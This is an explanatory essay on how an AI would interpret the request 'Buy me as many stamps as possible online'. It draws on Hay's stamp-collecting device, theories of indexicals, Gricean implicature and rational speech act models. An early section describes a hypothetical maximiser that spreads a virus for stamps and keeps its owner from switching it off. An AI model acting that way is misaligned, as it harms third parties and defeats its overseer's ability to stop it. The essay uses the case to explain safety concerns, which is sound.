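# How an AI would interpret "me" and open-ended instructions, and how much modelling of human intent that takes

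## The stamp-buying request and what an AI must settle to carry it out

An instruction in ordinary language contains only part of what the speaker wants. The listener supplies the rest from what they know about the speaker, the situation and how people normally behave. AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems might cause harm and how to prevent it, has long studied what happens when the listener is a machine. A machine may be very good at achieving its goal and still have a goal that differs from the speaker's. The request "Buy me as many stamps as possible online" illustrates most of the difficulties.

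Suppose that Anna, who collects stamps, says this to a human assistant. He takes "me" to mean Anna, so he has the stamps sent to her address and billed to her account. He buys postage stamps because Anna has no use for rubber ones. He takes "as many as possible" to mean as many as she can reasonably afford, and it does not occur to him to pay with a stolen card or borrow against her house. He asks when he cannot tell what she wants, such as whether she would prefer ten thousand cheap duplicates or fifty stamps that are missing from her albums. Almost none of this is in her request, and she would find it odd to have to say it.

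### Nick Hay's stamp collecting device

The stamp example comes from a thought experiment by Nick Hay, a computer scientist whose university work dealt with optimal agents. His short article "The Stamp Collecting Device", quoted at length in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Nick J. Hay, M.S*, describes a keen stamp collector and AI enthusiast who builds a machine to help with the hobby. The machine runs for one year and interacts with the world only by sending and receiving packets, small units of data, over an internet connection.

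The device contains a model of the universe that assigns a probability to each state the world might be in and predicts which packets will arrive. For every possible sequence of outgoing packets, the model simulates the effects through to the final state of the world and counts the stamps collected by then. The device then sends the sequence with the highest count.

Hay gives no formula, but the design comes down to a short one. Let p be a sequence of packets and s a state of the world at the end of the year. Let P(s | p) be the probability that the model assigns to s if the device sends p, and let N(s) be the number of stamps collected in s. The device sends the p that makes this sum as large as possible:

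Σ P(s | p) × N(s), added up over all states s

The sum is the average number of stamps to expect from p. Hay's sketch mentions only a count in the final state, and averaging is one natural way to fill it in. Suppose one sequence places bids at online auctions and almost certainly brings in 500 stamps. Another spreads a virus through other people's computers, with a one in a hundred chance of bringing in ten million stamps and otherwise none. The bids score 500 and the virus scores 100,000, so the device spreads the virus. The sum counts only stamps, so breaking the law, harming the computers' owners or damaging the collector's reputation doesn't lower a sequence's score.

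Nobody could build this machine as described. It has to consider every sequence of packets that fits into a year, and a full-sized packet on an ordinary network carries about 1,500 bytes, which allows more than 10^3,600 different packets. The design is an idealisation, useful because it shows what selecting by a count leads to when practical limits are ignored.

In Hay's story, the collector switches the device on and the world ends up full of stamps. Hay expects readers to object that infecting the internet for the sake of stamps seems stupid, so the device would realise the collector had something else in mind, ask whether there is a better goal, or settle for 170,000 stamps. He answers that the device's complete design has been described, and it includes no step for asking such questions: "It simply selects the output maximizing the number of stamps."

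To predict incoming packets, the model has to predict the people who send them, including the collector. An accurate model would therefore predict the collector's horror. But the rule for choosing packets uses that prediction only where the horror changes the number of stamps, for instance because the collector pulls the plug in March. Packet sequences that keep the collector away from the plug then score higher.

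Robert Miles, a science communicator who explains AI safety on YouTube, made the example widely known. He presented it in an eight-minute video on the channel Computerphile on 17 June 2015. TheTVDB's *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020) describes the video's theme as the danger of assuming that a general AI, one able to act across many kinds of task, will be the same as human intelligence. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), Miles describes a bot called Stampy, named after the stamp collector. Some of his videos had close to a million views by then. Stampy's AI Safety Info, a reference site on the risks of AI, also uses the name.

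Miles grants in the interview that it would be silly to build a powerful AI and have it collect stamps. He is also reluctant to say exactly what such a system would do, because any plan he could name is probably not the best one available to it. By February 2017 he was looking for something more concrete, according to TheTVDB's *General AI Won't Want You To Fix its Code* (2020).

### A counting rule and a sentence

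Hay's stamp count is a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, which an agent then tries to make as high as possible. An agent here is anything that has a goal and chooses actions to further it. On Clearer Thinking, Miles offers an even simpler utility function, which gives 1 to any world with a cup of tea on the desk and 0 to every other world. He adds that nothing real behaves exactly like a utility maximiser, though much of the thinking about AI systems relies on this simplification.

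The trouble comes from what the function leaves out. Money, time and materials are limited, so more of one thing nearly always means less of another, and an agent that counts only stamps will give up any amount of anything else for one more stamp. Miles thinks adding the missing items by hand helps little, because if a designer protects the twenty things he cares about most, the agent may still sacrifice the twenty-first.

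Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast, contrasts this with how people take instructions. A person told "I want you to make this number go up", about a bank balance, would probably see at once that they shouldn't hack the bank or break the law. An AI that simply maximises the balance has no way to reach that conclusion. Greenberg is right about such a maximiser, but his point does not apply to every AI that receives the instruction as a sentence.

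The collector builds a count into Hay's device instead of giving it a sentence to interpret. N(s) contains no "me" or "as many as possible" for the device to misunderstand. The collector did any interpreting himself when he wrote the rule. He had to decide whether a stamp in a neighbour's album counts, whether a stamp counts if a hijacked printer produced it last night, and whether the stamps must legally belong to him. Hay skips these details with a joke about the margin being too small. The rule means exactly what it computes, so if the result is a catastrophe, the mistake lies in the rule that the collector wrote.

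The instruction "Buy me as many stamps as possible online" does not fully specify what an AI should do, so the AI has to settle the rest before it can act.

The principal is the person or body whose instructions the AI is meant to carry out, here Anna. A reading is one possible interpretation of an instruction. Anna's request has many readings, such as spending up to this month's hobby budget on postage stamps, spending everything in the account, buying the cheapest stamps on the market regardless of kind, or buying stamps for posting letters. Speaker meaning is what a person intends to get across, as opposed to what the words literally mean. Taken literally, Anna asks for the largest number of stamps that anyone could buy online for her, with no limit on cost. She means something closer to "get me a good haul", and a competent listener picks the reading that fits what she means.

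Byford and Miles, in *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles* (2021), discuss a similar gap, which they call the specification problem. Miles describes it as when "the thing you said is not the thing you meant". For example, a system that maximised human happiness might leave everyone on a heroin drip, which nobody intended. Miles is talking about goals that people specify for a machine to optimise, but his phrase fits spoken requests just as well. The listener can close the gap in a spoken request, as Anna's assistant does without thinking, whereas only the designer can close it in a utility function, and only in advance.

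A single system could also combine both. An AI might turn Anna's sentence into a count of stamps and pass the count to a process like Hay's. The AI would have plenty to interpret, and a small error in interpretation would have large effects, because the second stage would pursue the count and ignore anything the first stage left out.

### Four questions about the request

For an AI that does receive the sentence, four questions need separate answers: who "me" is, what the speaker is asking for, whether the AI acts on what it understands, and how much it must model the speaker. An AI can do well on some of these and badly on others, but they are easy to confuse because a good human assistant gets all four right at once.

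It seems easy to tell who "me" refers to when Anna types the request herself. It is harder when Anna emails the sentence to her colleague Ben, and Ben forwards it to his own AI with the words "please deal with this". The AI's principal is now Ben, but "me" still refers to Anna, so an AI that takes "me" to mean its principal will send the stamps to the wrong house. Philosophers of language have theories of how words like "me" get their reference, but the stamp request poses some difficulty for those theories.

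An AI that has correctly identified Anna may still spend her rent money on stamps. What she is asking for depends on the kind of stamps, the budget, the deadline and the permissible means, but she says only that the AI should buy them online. Even "possible" is incomplete, because much more is possible if the AI can take out loans in her name than if it must stay within her means. Her instruction is underspecified, meaning that it leaves open something the AI must settle before it can act. Most instructions are underspecified to some degree.

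An AI could work out precisely what Anna means and still do something else, so better language skills do not settle whether it will act on what it understands. The essay *alignment is proven tractable* treats understanding ambiguous language and implementing values as separate parts of the problem. It reports that language models can reliably infer which of several possible meanings a user intends, that they often ask when they cannot tell, and that they are not excessively literal in the manner of a genie. It also finds that they comply with the spirit of requests, but it calls the overall problem tractable rather than solved. Hay's device interprets nothing, but it shows that a machine can contain accurate information about a person's wishes without that information guiding its choices. So even if a sufficiently intelligent AI would interpret its instructions correctly, it does not follow,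 as is commonly claimed, that it would do the right thing.

How much the AI has to know or guess about the speaker depends on the request. Some requests take little more than a dictionary and a grammar to interpret. For the stamps, the AI needs at least a rough idea of Anna's budget and collection. Other requests require it to work out more than what the speaker means. The same essay mentions a hypothetical child who asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, and a language model that correctly inferred it should tell the child to ask their parents. The child means the question literally. To answer well, the model had to guess that the dog was dead, that the parents had made up the farm, and that they would want to handle the subject themselves. The last two guesses are about people who were not part of the conversation.

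Some proposals go much further and ask the AI to act on wishes that the speaker has not yet formed. The forum discussion *Alignment* considers the instruction to do what a certain person would have wanted after careful thought. One objection there is that a language model would just produce text that looks statistically like a continuation of the prompt. That objection fits a model trained only to continue internet text better than it fits current systems, which have had much more training and carry out long tasks. Still, mentioning a hypothetical wish in an instruction does not tell the AI what the wish is. Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition goes further still, asking an AI to act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and thought better.

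*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues for the more modest aim of building, roughly, an AI that follows our instructions in safe ways. It argues that people do not need to build one whose long-term goals they would be happy to see it pursue with full force. According to the essay, this aim should leave much more room for error. If that is right, an AI can buy Anna's stamps with a partly mistaken picture of her, as long as it stays within limits she would accept and stops when she tells it to. Hay's device has no such tolerance, because anything the collector left out of the count would be gone by the end of the year.

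## Whom the word "me" refers to

In the request "Buy me as many stamps as possible online", "me" refers to Anna if Anna types it and to Ben if Ben does. Philosophers call words like "me", "here", "now" and "tomorrow" indexicals, because their reference depends on who says them, where and when. An AI should have little trouble with "me" as long as one person composes the request, types it, pays for the stamps and receives them, but in offices and families different people often do these things.

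### Character and content

Most later work on indexicals starts from David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1977), which distinguishes two kinds of meaning. A word's character is the rule competent speakers know, and it is the same at every use. The rule for "I" is that it refers to the speaker or writer, and "me" is only another grammatical form of "I". A word's content is what it contributes on a particular occasion, which for "me" is a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John and Mary, who both say "I am hungry". The sentence has the same character both times, but John has said that John is hungry and Mary has said that Mary is.

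Kaplan represents both as functions, rules that take an input and return an output. For a whole sentence they are:

character: context → content

content: circumstance → true or false

A context is the situation in which someone uses the words, including the speaker, time, place and state of the world. A circumstance is any situation, real or imagined, in which we check whether what the speaker said is true. Kaplan's example is "I do not exist". This is false whenever he says it, but what he says would have been true if he had never been born. We check this by imagining a world without Kaplan. It doesn't matter who is speaking in that world, because the context has already settled that "I" refers to Kaplan, and we check what he said about that same person in every circumstance.

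Kaplan discusses statements, but the point also applies to requests, where the circumstances are the possible outcomes. Suppose an AI turns Anna's request into a count of stamps and compares plans by that count. If it settles at the start that "me" is Anna, it counts Anna's stamps in each outcome. If it instead stores the description "the person who gives me instructions" and looks in each outcome for whoever fits, an outcome in which a thief has taken over Anna's account and has many stamps would count as a success.

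On Kaplan's account, "me" refers to the speaker, whatever the speaker intends or believes. If Anna says "me" while pointing at Ben, or while convinced that she is someone else, she still refers to Anna. Kaplan adds that his theory concerns the meaning of words and leaves aside what a speaker means by them. So if Anna types "buy me" when she meant to type "buy my mother", the word still refers to Anna, but a good assistant who knows about her mother's birthday will check whom she meant.

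### Why Anna cannot replace "me" with her own name

Replacing "me" with Anna's name loses something, even though both refer to her, as John Perry showed in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar across a supermarket floor, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, and the trail got thicker with every lap. Then he realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

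Perry would put his new belief as "I am making a mess". The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would not explain why he stopped, because he would have stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry", which still contains "I". The same problem arises if he thinks of himself under a description, such as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, because he would still have to believe that he was that philosopher. The description might not even fit him, if he had forgotten that he had shaved that morning and gone to a different store.

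Perry could have a true belief about himself without realizing it was about him. He imagines a mirror at each end of the counter. He sees himself, takes the reflection for another shopper and thinks, correctly, "he is making a mess". That belief would make him push the cart faster to catch the other shopper. Perry calls "I" an essential indexical because the explanation of what he does fails without it.

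Perry's solution is to separate what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. Everyone who is ready to say "I am making a mess" is in the same state and will look into their own cart, though each has a belief about a different person. Kaplan quotes another of Perry's examples. If you and I each think "a bear is about to attack me", we both roll up in a ball, but if we both think that the bear is about to attack me, I roll up and you run for help.

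An AI could make the shopper's mistake while buying stamps. Suppose it is bidding at an auction on Anna's behalf and a rival keeps raising the price. The rival is a second bidding process that the same AI started earlier and lost track of. The AI may know the rival's account number and bidding history and still go on bidding. It has a reason to stop only when it works out that the account is its own.

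David Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, concludes more generally that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. He had previously thought of a belief as directed at a proposition, meaning the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. He imagines two gods who know exactly which world they live in, and therefore know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is. If one of them found out, he would know more than before, but he would not have learned a new proposition. On Lewis's account, he would have come to ascribe a property to himself, such as living on the tallest mountain. Lewis calls attitudes of this kind de se, Latin for "about oneself".

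Desires work the same way. Someone who wants to be healthy wants to have a certain property. A god who was perfectly content with his world could still want to be the one with the manna.

Two older terms, de re and de dicto, help distinguish de se wishes from other kinds. Anna's wish for the particular Penny Black in a dealer's window is de re, about a specific thing. Her wish for the cheapest stamp in the catalogue, whichever that turns out to be, is de dicto, about whatever fits a description. Her wish to have stamps herself is de se. If she forgot who she was, she could still want stamps for herself without wanting anything for a person called Anna.

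Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the idea that "I" is special in this way, and argued in 2013 that the whole topic is an illusion. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry explains what he meant by "essential indexical" and maintains that there are some in that sense.

The dispute matters less for Anna's AI than it might seem to. The AI is in the position of the friend who runs for help: it has to respond to Anna's "me" by doing something for Anna, and for that it needs to know which person she is. Her name is good enough for the AI even if it could not replace "me" in Anna's own thinking. (An AI that copied her wish word for word, "me" included, would be another matter.)

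### Notes, recordings and typists

Kaplan's rule refers to "the speaker or writer" as if there were always exactly one. When Anna dictates a letter to her assistant Carl, Carl types every "I", but each one refers to Anna. In one verse of Paul's letter to the Romans, the scribe greets the readers himself, and "I" refers to the scribe. The rule still holds in both cases if "writer" means the person whose message it is. But the reader still has to work out whose message it is, and a record of who typed it isn't enough to establish that.

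Quotation marks can change whom "me" refers to. If Carl writes to the AI, 'Anna said "buy me some stamps"', the stamps are for Anna, but if he writes, 'Anna said to buy me some stamps', they are for Carl.

Recordings cause a different problem. On Kaplan's account, nobody can say "I am here now" falsely, since speakers are always where they are when they speak. "I am not here now" should then never be true, yet callers who hear it on an answering machine accept it. Sidelle (1991), in *The Answering Machine Paradox*, notes that almost all theorists agreed on the assumptions behind this result: "I" refers to the utterer, "here" to the place of utterance and "now" to its time. The answering machine mainly challenges the assumptions about "here" and "now", but a note can challenge the one about "I". Suppose Anna is on holiday and students keep waiting outside her office. Ben, who works next door,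 writes "I am not here today" on a note and sticks it to her door. Ben wrote the note and is at work, but the students take it to be about Anna, and they seem to be right.

One response is to keep the utterer as the referent but be more careful about what counts as an utterance. In *Indexicals and Communicative Affordances*, Briciu distinguishes the token, which is the ink or the sound, from the utterance, which is an intentional act of communication. Someone who makes a STOP sign isn't telling anyone to stop, but a traffic officer who later uses it is. Likewise, someone who records a voicemail greeting produces a token, then utters it from a distance each time the machine plays it to a caller as planned. This account works for messages that people set up for themselves, but Ben's note is harder to explain. A defender could say that Ben only made the token and that Anna is the utterer, but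 Anna doesn't know about the note and intends nothing by it.

In *On Detonating*, Radulescu (2025) objects more generally that the timing of the speech act is a poor basis for explaining "now". People have firm views about what the word refers to in such messages but no clear idea when the speech act takes place.

Stefano Predelli answers that we should interpret the words in the context the writer intends, which may differ from the one in which they were written. Ben intends students to read the note as if it came from Anna, so "I" refers to Anna. It is hard to say, though, how much the writer's intention can determine what a word refers to. Radulescu discusses a version of one of Predelli's cases, in which someone leaves a note reading "I am not here now" for a reader at 6 p.m., but the reader arrives at 10 p.m. Predelli says "now" refers to 6 p.m., Dylan Dodd and Paula Sweeney say it refers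 to 10 p.m., and Briciu, in earlier work, says it refers to nothing.

Intention-based views also face the Humpty Dumpty problem, named after the Lewis Carroll character whose words mean whatever he chooses. If intention alone determined what "I" refers to, Ben could sign a dealer's form that reads "I will pay for these stamps", privately intend "I" to refer to Anna, and owe nothing. In his account of "now", Radulescu avoids this problem by letting speakers choose only from a short list of rules that everyone who knows the language has learned.

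Eros Corazza, William Fish and Jonathan Gorvett appeal to social convention instead. By convention, a note on an office door is about the person whose office it is, whatever the writer had in mind. In *Shifty Characters*, Michaelson similarly suggests that "I" on an answering machine refers to the owner of the phone line. He concedes that "owner" can't be quite right, because on a work line it would make "I" refer to the employer.

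Briciu objects that the conventions do not correspond to the medium. In a video will, "Today I met with my lawyer" is about the day of recording, while "Today you all received a phone call from my attorney" is about the day the family watches it. The objection is a good one for "today" but much weaker against a theory of "I", since "I" and "my" both refer to the person making the will. A shared office is a harder case for convention, because the "I" in a note saying "I'll be back at noon" could refer to anyone who works there.

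On all these theories, "me" in an ordinary typed request refers to Anna. The theories differ when someone produces words on another's behalf, as AI agents do when they pass work along. Convention may eventually settle such cases. Michaelson argues that conventions for a new device develop as people use it repeatedly and find that a regular pattern helps them understand each other. Messages between AI agents are too recent for anyone to rely on such a pattern.

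### Recipient, payer and owner

In "buy me stamps", "me" marks the person the stamps are for. It doesn't specify who pays for them or who will own them. Lewis makes a similar point about someone who says they want a cat. Most likely they want its company, but they might want to be its legal owner, and we can't tell which from the words alone.

Suppose a family shares a shopping account in Anna's name and has a voice assistant in the kitchen. Anna's nine-year-old daughter, Lena, tells it, "Buy me as many stamps as possible online." Anyone in the kitchen would understand that "me" is Lena, but an AI that borrowed the voicemail convention would take it to mean Anna, the account holder. Whether Lena may spend her mother's money is a separate question of permission, so the AI can understand that the stamps are for Lena and still ask Anna before buying any.

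At work, Anna runs the office of a small firm and uses the firm's account. "Me" still means Anna, just as "I" in her work voicemail greeting means Anna, not the firm. But if she wants stamps for the office post, the firm should pay for them and own them, and Anna only takes delivery. If she wants them for her albums, she should pay for them herself. To get this right, the AI needs to know what the stamps are for. It also may not be able to rely on the login to identify "me", because Carl could be logged in under his own name and typing what Anna dictates.

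In the email that Ben forwarded to his own AI, "me" just as clearly means Anna, provided the AI can see the header. The stamps are for her, but the AI would charge Ben's card, so a human assistant would probably ask him, "Are you paying for these?" If Ben pastes the sentence into a new message without the header, the AI has good reason to think "me" means Ben, and Ben is responsible for the mistake.

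Ben's inbox also contains messages from strangers, and some of them say "send me your stamps". Here too "me" clearly refers to the sender, but the AI should send nothing, because the stranger is not its principal. Radulescu repeats an example from the philosopher Claudia Bianchi, in which Homer leaves a note reading "Don't leave" on the butler's bed. Marge finds it and thinks Homer is begging her to stay, but he was addressing the butler. An AI that reads mail therefore has to work out whom a message addresses, as well as whom "me" refers to.

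### Passing the request to another AI

Suppose Anna gives her request to the planner, an AI that plans her errands. The planner decides that another AI, the buyer, is better at online auctions, and forwards the work to it.

1. Anna types "Buy me as many stamps as possible online" to the planner. The writer is Anna, so "me" refers to Anna.
2. The planner sends the buyer the same sentence, unchanged and with no mention of Anna. The rule for "me" is the same as before, but the writer is now the planner, so "me" refers to the planner.
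3. The buyer looks up the planner's details, finds the address of the company that runs it, and has the stamps delivered there.

Both AIs understood the English correctly. The planner went wrong because it copied the words into a new context, where they had a different content. Kaplan cites the logician Gottlob Frege's observation that to say on Wednesday what you said on Tuesday with the word "today", you have to say "yesterday". Similarly, "buy me stamps" has to become "buy Anna Berg stamps" when somebody else sends it.

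Kaplan notes that sentences whose content is the same whoever says them are useful for leaving historical records. They are also useful for instructions that are relayed many times. The table compares four messages the planner might send and shows what happens to each if the buyer forwards it unchanged to a third AI.

| Message from the planner | Recipient, as the buyer reads it | Recipient, as the third AI reads it |
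|---|---|---|
| Buy me stamps | the planner | the buyer |
| Buy my user stamps | Anna | the buyer's user, which may be the planner |
| Buy Anna Berg stamps | Anna | Anna |
| Anna Berg wrote: "Buy me stamps" | Anna | Anna |

There may be several Anna Bergs, so the name should come with an address or a customer number. The quotation in the last row also preserves Anna's exact wording, which helps if a later AI has to decide what she meant by "as many as possible". Neither message specifies whose card the buyer should use. Other indexicals need the same care. If Anna asks for the stamps "by tomorrow" and the planner forwards her words after midnight, the buyer will think it has an extra day.

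Perry's supermarket example shows that names can't always replace indexicals. An AI given the instruction "Agent 12 must confirm the price before bidding" won't know that the instruction applies to it unless it knows that it is agent 12. So the planner should refer to Anna by name and to the AI it is writing to as "you". Experiments are needed to find out how reliably language models do this.

### Cases that would divide human listeners

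People who knew the facts would agree on who "me" is in the kitchen, at the firm and in the forwarded email, but they would not agree in every case. Suppose Ben wants to surprise Anna for her birthday. He sits down at her computer, where she is still logged in, and types "Buy me as many stamps as possible online". Kaplan's rule, taken at face value, makes "me" refer to Ben. On Predelli's view "me" refers to Anna, because Ben intends the AI to read the message as coming from her. A convention that "me" is the account holder would give the same result. If Ben wanted the stamps for himself, his intention would make "me" refer to him, while the convention would still make it refer to Anna. I doubt that ordinary listeners would all agree about either version.

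If Anna makes her request on Monday and dies on Wednesday, "me" in Monday's message still refers to Anna, not to her heirs. But her death makes it unclear what the assistant should do. Careful assistants could disagree about whether to withdraw the open bids at once or leave them in place until the family has been told.

The case is stranger if Anna records a request for her AI to play after her death. Briciu holds that people can perform utterances in this way after they have died. Roy Sorensen had objected that a speaker must believe what she asserts, and the dead believe nothing. Briciu replies that the conditions for a successful assertion are slightly different when a recording device is involved. The objection already seems weaker for requests, since executors routinely carry out the wishes of the dead.

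Suppose a machine makes a perfect copy of Anna, memories included, before the request. "Me" then refers to whichever woman types the request, so she gets the stamps, however alike the two are. Kaplan imagines identical twins, Castor and Pollux, whose states of mind are also identical. Each says "My brother was born before I was", but only one of them is right, because "I" refers to a different twin each time.

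If the machine copies Anna after she requests the stamps but before it delivers them, two women remember typing the request, and each wants the stamps for herself. If the original stayed in her kitchen and the copy woke up in a laboratory, most people would send the stamps to the original. If the machine instead divided Anna and regrew each half into a whole person, "me" would still refer to the woman who typed the request under Kaplan's rule, but the rule would not determine which of the two she has become. That depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers have not agreed on.

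This problem is quite ordinary for software. An AI agent can ask another to "send me the results", and the first agent's operator can then replace it with three copies before the results arrive. The operator can specify in advance which copy should get them. Anna could also have said in advance who should get her stamps, but hardly anyone would think to do that. One could try to work out what she would have said if she had thought of it, but after the division each of the two women could sincerely claim that Anna would have chosen her.

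## What "as many stamps as possible" asks for

An AI that knows "me" is Anna knows where to send the stamps, but not how many to buy. Her human assistant buys a sensible number even though her words set no limit. Philosophers and linguists have a fairly detailed account of how a listener works out a sensible number from such words.

### Cooperation between speaker and listener

The best-known account is Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which treats conversation as a joint effort. Under his cooperative principle, people contribute what the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that point. The principle's more specific maxims are to give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, to say only what one believes and has evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear.

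Listeners use these maxims to work out what a speaker means beyond what she says. In one of Grice's examples, a driver beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The answer would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was closed, so the driver concludes that it is probably open and has petrol to sell. Grice calls a meaning conveyed this way an implicature. To work one out, the hearer needs the conventional meaning of the words, the context and some background knowledge, and both people must assume they share all this.

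Grice wrote his maxims for exchanging information and remarked that they would need to be broadened to cover attempts to direct what other people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* adds that commands fall outside his strict definition of implicature, which covers only what people convey by saying that something is the case. But Grice's own comparisons with practical help make it easy to extend the maxims to requests. If I am mending a car and need four screws, he writes, I expect you to hand me four and not two or six. Anna asks for "as many as possible" instead of a number, but she still expects help that fits her project of building a collection on a private income.

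The assistant can also infer from Anna's silence about money that he should keep to her usual spending. If she had wanted him to empty her savings account, she would have known that he couldn't guess it, and a cooperative speaker would have told him. Anna can cancel the implicature by adding "and I don't mind using the savings".

There may be no exact sum for him to discover. Grice points out that several explanations of a remark can fit equally well, which leaves the implicature indeterminate. Anna may have had "about the usual" in mind, and £60 would suit her just as well as £70.

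### The range of "possible"

People rarely use words like "all" and "every" without an unstated restriction. When someone tidying up after a party says "Every bottle is empty", they mean every bottle in the house. Theorists disagree about where the restriction comes from. On one view, the sentence contains unpronounced words, such as "that we bought". On another, the noun has a hidden variable whose value comes from the context.

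One objection to the unpronounced words is that too many different phrases would fit. "That we bought" and "in this kitchen" may cover exactly the same bottles, and nothing in the conversation favours either phrase. The choice hardly matters for bottles, but it can matter for Anna's AI, because "as many as I can afford" and "as many as I usually buy" might lead to the same order this month and to very different orders after she inherits a house.

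"Possible" needs a restriction too. Angelika Kratzer argued in 1977 that "must" and "can" express relative modality. What someone can do depends on what the speaker holds fixed, such as the law, a bank balance or the laws of physics.

Romero (2013), in *Modal Superlatives*, analyses close relatives of Anna's phrase. "John bought the largest possible present" can mean that John bought as large a present as it was possible for him, or for anyone, to buy. Romero discusses a definition by the linguist Bernhard Schwarz, which for stamps would come to this:

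for every number n: if the AI buys at least n stamps in some accessible world, it buys at least n stamps in the actual world

A world here is a complete way things might go, and the accessible worlds are those that count as possible for the purposes of the sentence. The formula doesn't specify which worlds those are. Tovena and Fleury (2023) discuss an Italian sentence meaning that Luisa was "the most unperturbed possible", and take it to mean that she was as calm as that type of situation allows. For Anna, the type of situation is a collector shopping for her hobby.

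Suppose stamps cost 20 pence each and Anna usually spends £60 a month on them. She has £2,000 in the bank and could borrow £30,000. How many stamps she has asked for depends on what counts as possible.

| What counts as possible | Stamps |
|---|---|
| Keeping to her usual monthly spending | 300 |
| Spending the whole balance | 10,000 |
| Spending the balance and the loan | 160,000 |
| Using any means, including fraud | as many as anyone can get hold of |

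All four rows use the ordinary meaning of "as many as possible". An assistant who buys 300 stamps follows her words just as faithfully as an AI that defrauds dealers to get ten million.

### What Anna leaves unsaid

Money is only one of the things she leaves open. Her request also gives no answer on the following points:

- what the budget has to cover, since postage, auction fees and import duty can cost more than cheap stamps do
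- which means are legal and honest, which rules out stolen cards and probably also rules out bidding from several accounts at once
- whether duplicates count, because a thousand copies of one stamp raise the total and add almost nothing to an album
- where the stamps will go, as 300 fit in an envelope and ten million would not fit in a flat
- what happens to other people, such as the collectors who find that a dealer's whole stock has gone
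- when to stop, since Anna gives no date and the AI could place another order every month

Any honest adult could decide whether stolen cards are acceptable without having met Anna. Deciding whether to include duplicates requires knowing her preferences, because some collectors want them for trading and others don't want them.

Anna might not be able to fix this by writing a longer request. John Searle argues in *Literal meaning* (2012), an essay that first appeared in the 1970s, that the literal meaning of a sentence generally applies only relative to a set of background assumptions. Recanati (2002), in *The limits of expressibility*, presents Searle's examples. A customer who orders a steak with fried potatoes takes for granted that the waiter won't deliver it to his house, encase it in concrete or stuff it into his pockets. "Cut" has the same meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake",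 yet someone who stabs the lawn with a knife or runs a lawnmower over the cake has disobeyed the order.

These assumptions are not implicatures in Grice's sense. The customer has never thought about concrete, so he isn't hinting at anything about it. An AI that looked only for what Anna had in mind when she typed would therefore miss much of what she relies on.

Recanati lists three properties of such assumptions. First, their number is indefinite. Second, changing them changes what counts as carrying out the order. In a town where people buy turf in strips, "cut the grass" could mean slicing it. Third, nobody can spell them out without relying on further assumptions, because the added words need interpreting too. If Anna adds "spend no more than £60", the AI has to know whether she means per order or altogether, and whether it can spend refunded money again.

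Searle had earlier defended the principle that speakers can say whatever they can mean. The philosopher Jerrold Katz held a similar view and thought that people leave things to context mainly for brevity. Searle maintained that his later examples fit the principle, but Recanati argues that they conflict with its most natural interpretation. Recanati seems right, but Anna's request doesn't have to be complete. It only needs enough detail for its listener, and one short sentence is enough for her human assistant.

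### Weighing three readings

The rational speech act model turns this kind of interpretation into a calculation. *PragReST* (2026) credits the model to Frank and Goodman (2012) and describes it as recursive reasoning between speakers and listeners, in which the listener considers what a speaker would have said and the speaker chooses words by predicting how a listener would interpret them.

*A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020) illustrates it with a game about three faces. One has a moustache, one has glasses and a moustache, and one has a hat and glasses. A speaker thinking of one of them says "glasses". Two faces fit, but a speaker who meant the one with the hat could have said "hat" and left no doubt. The listener should therefore lean towards the face with glasses and a moustache.

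The model builds this up in three steps, where m is a meaning, u is an utterance and ∝ means "is proportional to":

literal listener: L0(m | u) ∝ l(m, u) × P(m)

speaker: S(u | m) ∝ exp(α × [log L0(m | u) − cost(u)])

pragmatic listener: L1(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) × P(m)

P(m) is the prior, or how likely the listener thought m was before hearing anything. In the simplest version, l(m, u) is 1 if the words fit the meaning and 0 if they don't. As *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) explains, the logarithm measures how informative the words are to a literal listener. The cost term represents the effort of saying the words, and α is how consistently the speaker picks the best option.

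This example assumes equal priors, no utterance costs and α = 1. A literal listener who hears "glasses" gives each of the two faces with glasses a probability of 1/2. A speaker who means the face with the hat says "hat" two-thirds of the time and "glasses" one-third of the time. A speaker who means the face with glasses and a moustache has two equally vague words to choose from, so says "glasses" half the time. The pragmatic listener weighs 1/2 against 1/3 and assigns 60% to the face with glasses and a moustache and 40% to the face with the hat.

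Anna's request needs only the last step. The numbers below are invented for illustration. The third column gives the chance that someone who meant a given reading would have chosen Anna's words, and the fourth is the prior multiplied by that chance. Dividing each product by the sum of the products, 0.32005, gives the posterior, which is how likely the reading is once the listener has heard the request.

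| Reading | Prior | Chance of these words | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Her usual spending | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 84% |
| 2. Her whole bank balance | 0.0999 | 0.5 | 0.04995 | 16% |
| 3. Any means whatever | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.03% |

Someone who means reading 1 has many other ways to ask, such as "get me some stamps", so the chance of these words is only 0.3. For someone who means reading 3, the chance is 1. Reading 3 still ends up with a probability of about one in 3,200, because the words favour it over reading 1 by a factor of just over three, which is too little to offset priors that favour reading 1 by a factor of 9,000.

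A listener who knows English perfectly but nothing about people would start with equal priors. After hearing the same sentence, the listener's posteriors would be 17%, 28% and 56%, making "any means whatever" the most likely reading. If Anna has instead been saying for weeks that she wants to put her savings into stamps, the priors might be 0.2, 0.7999 and 0.0001, and the probability of reading 2 rises to 87%. In both cases, the grammar and the chances in the third column stay the same.

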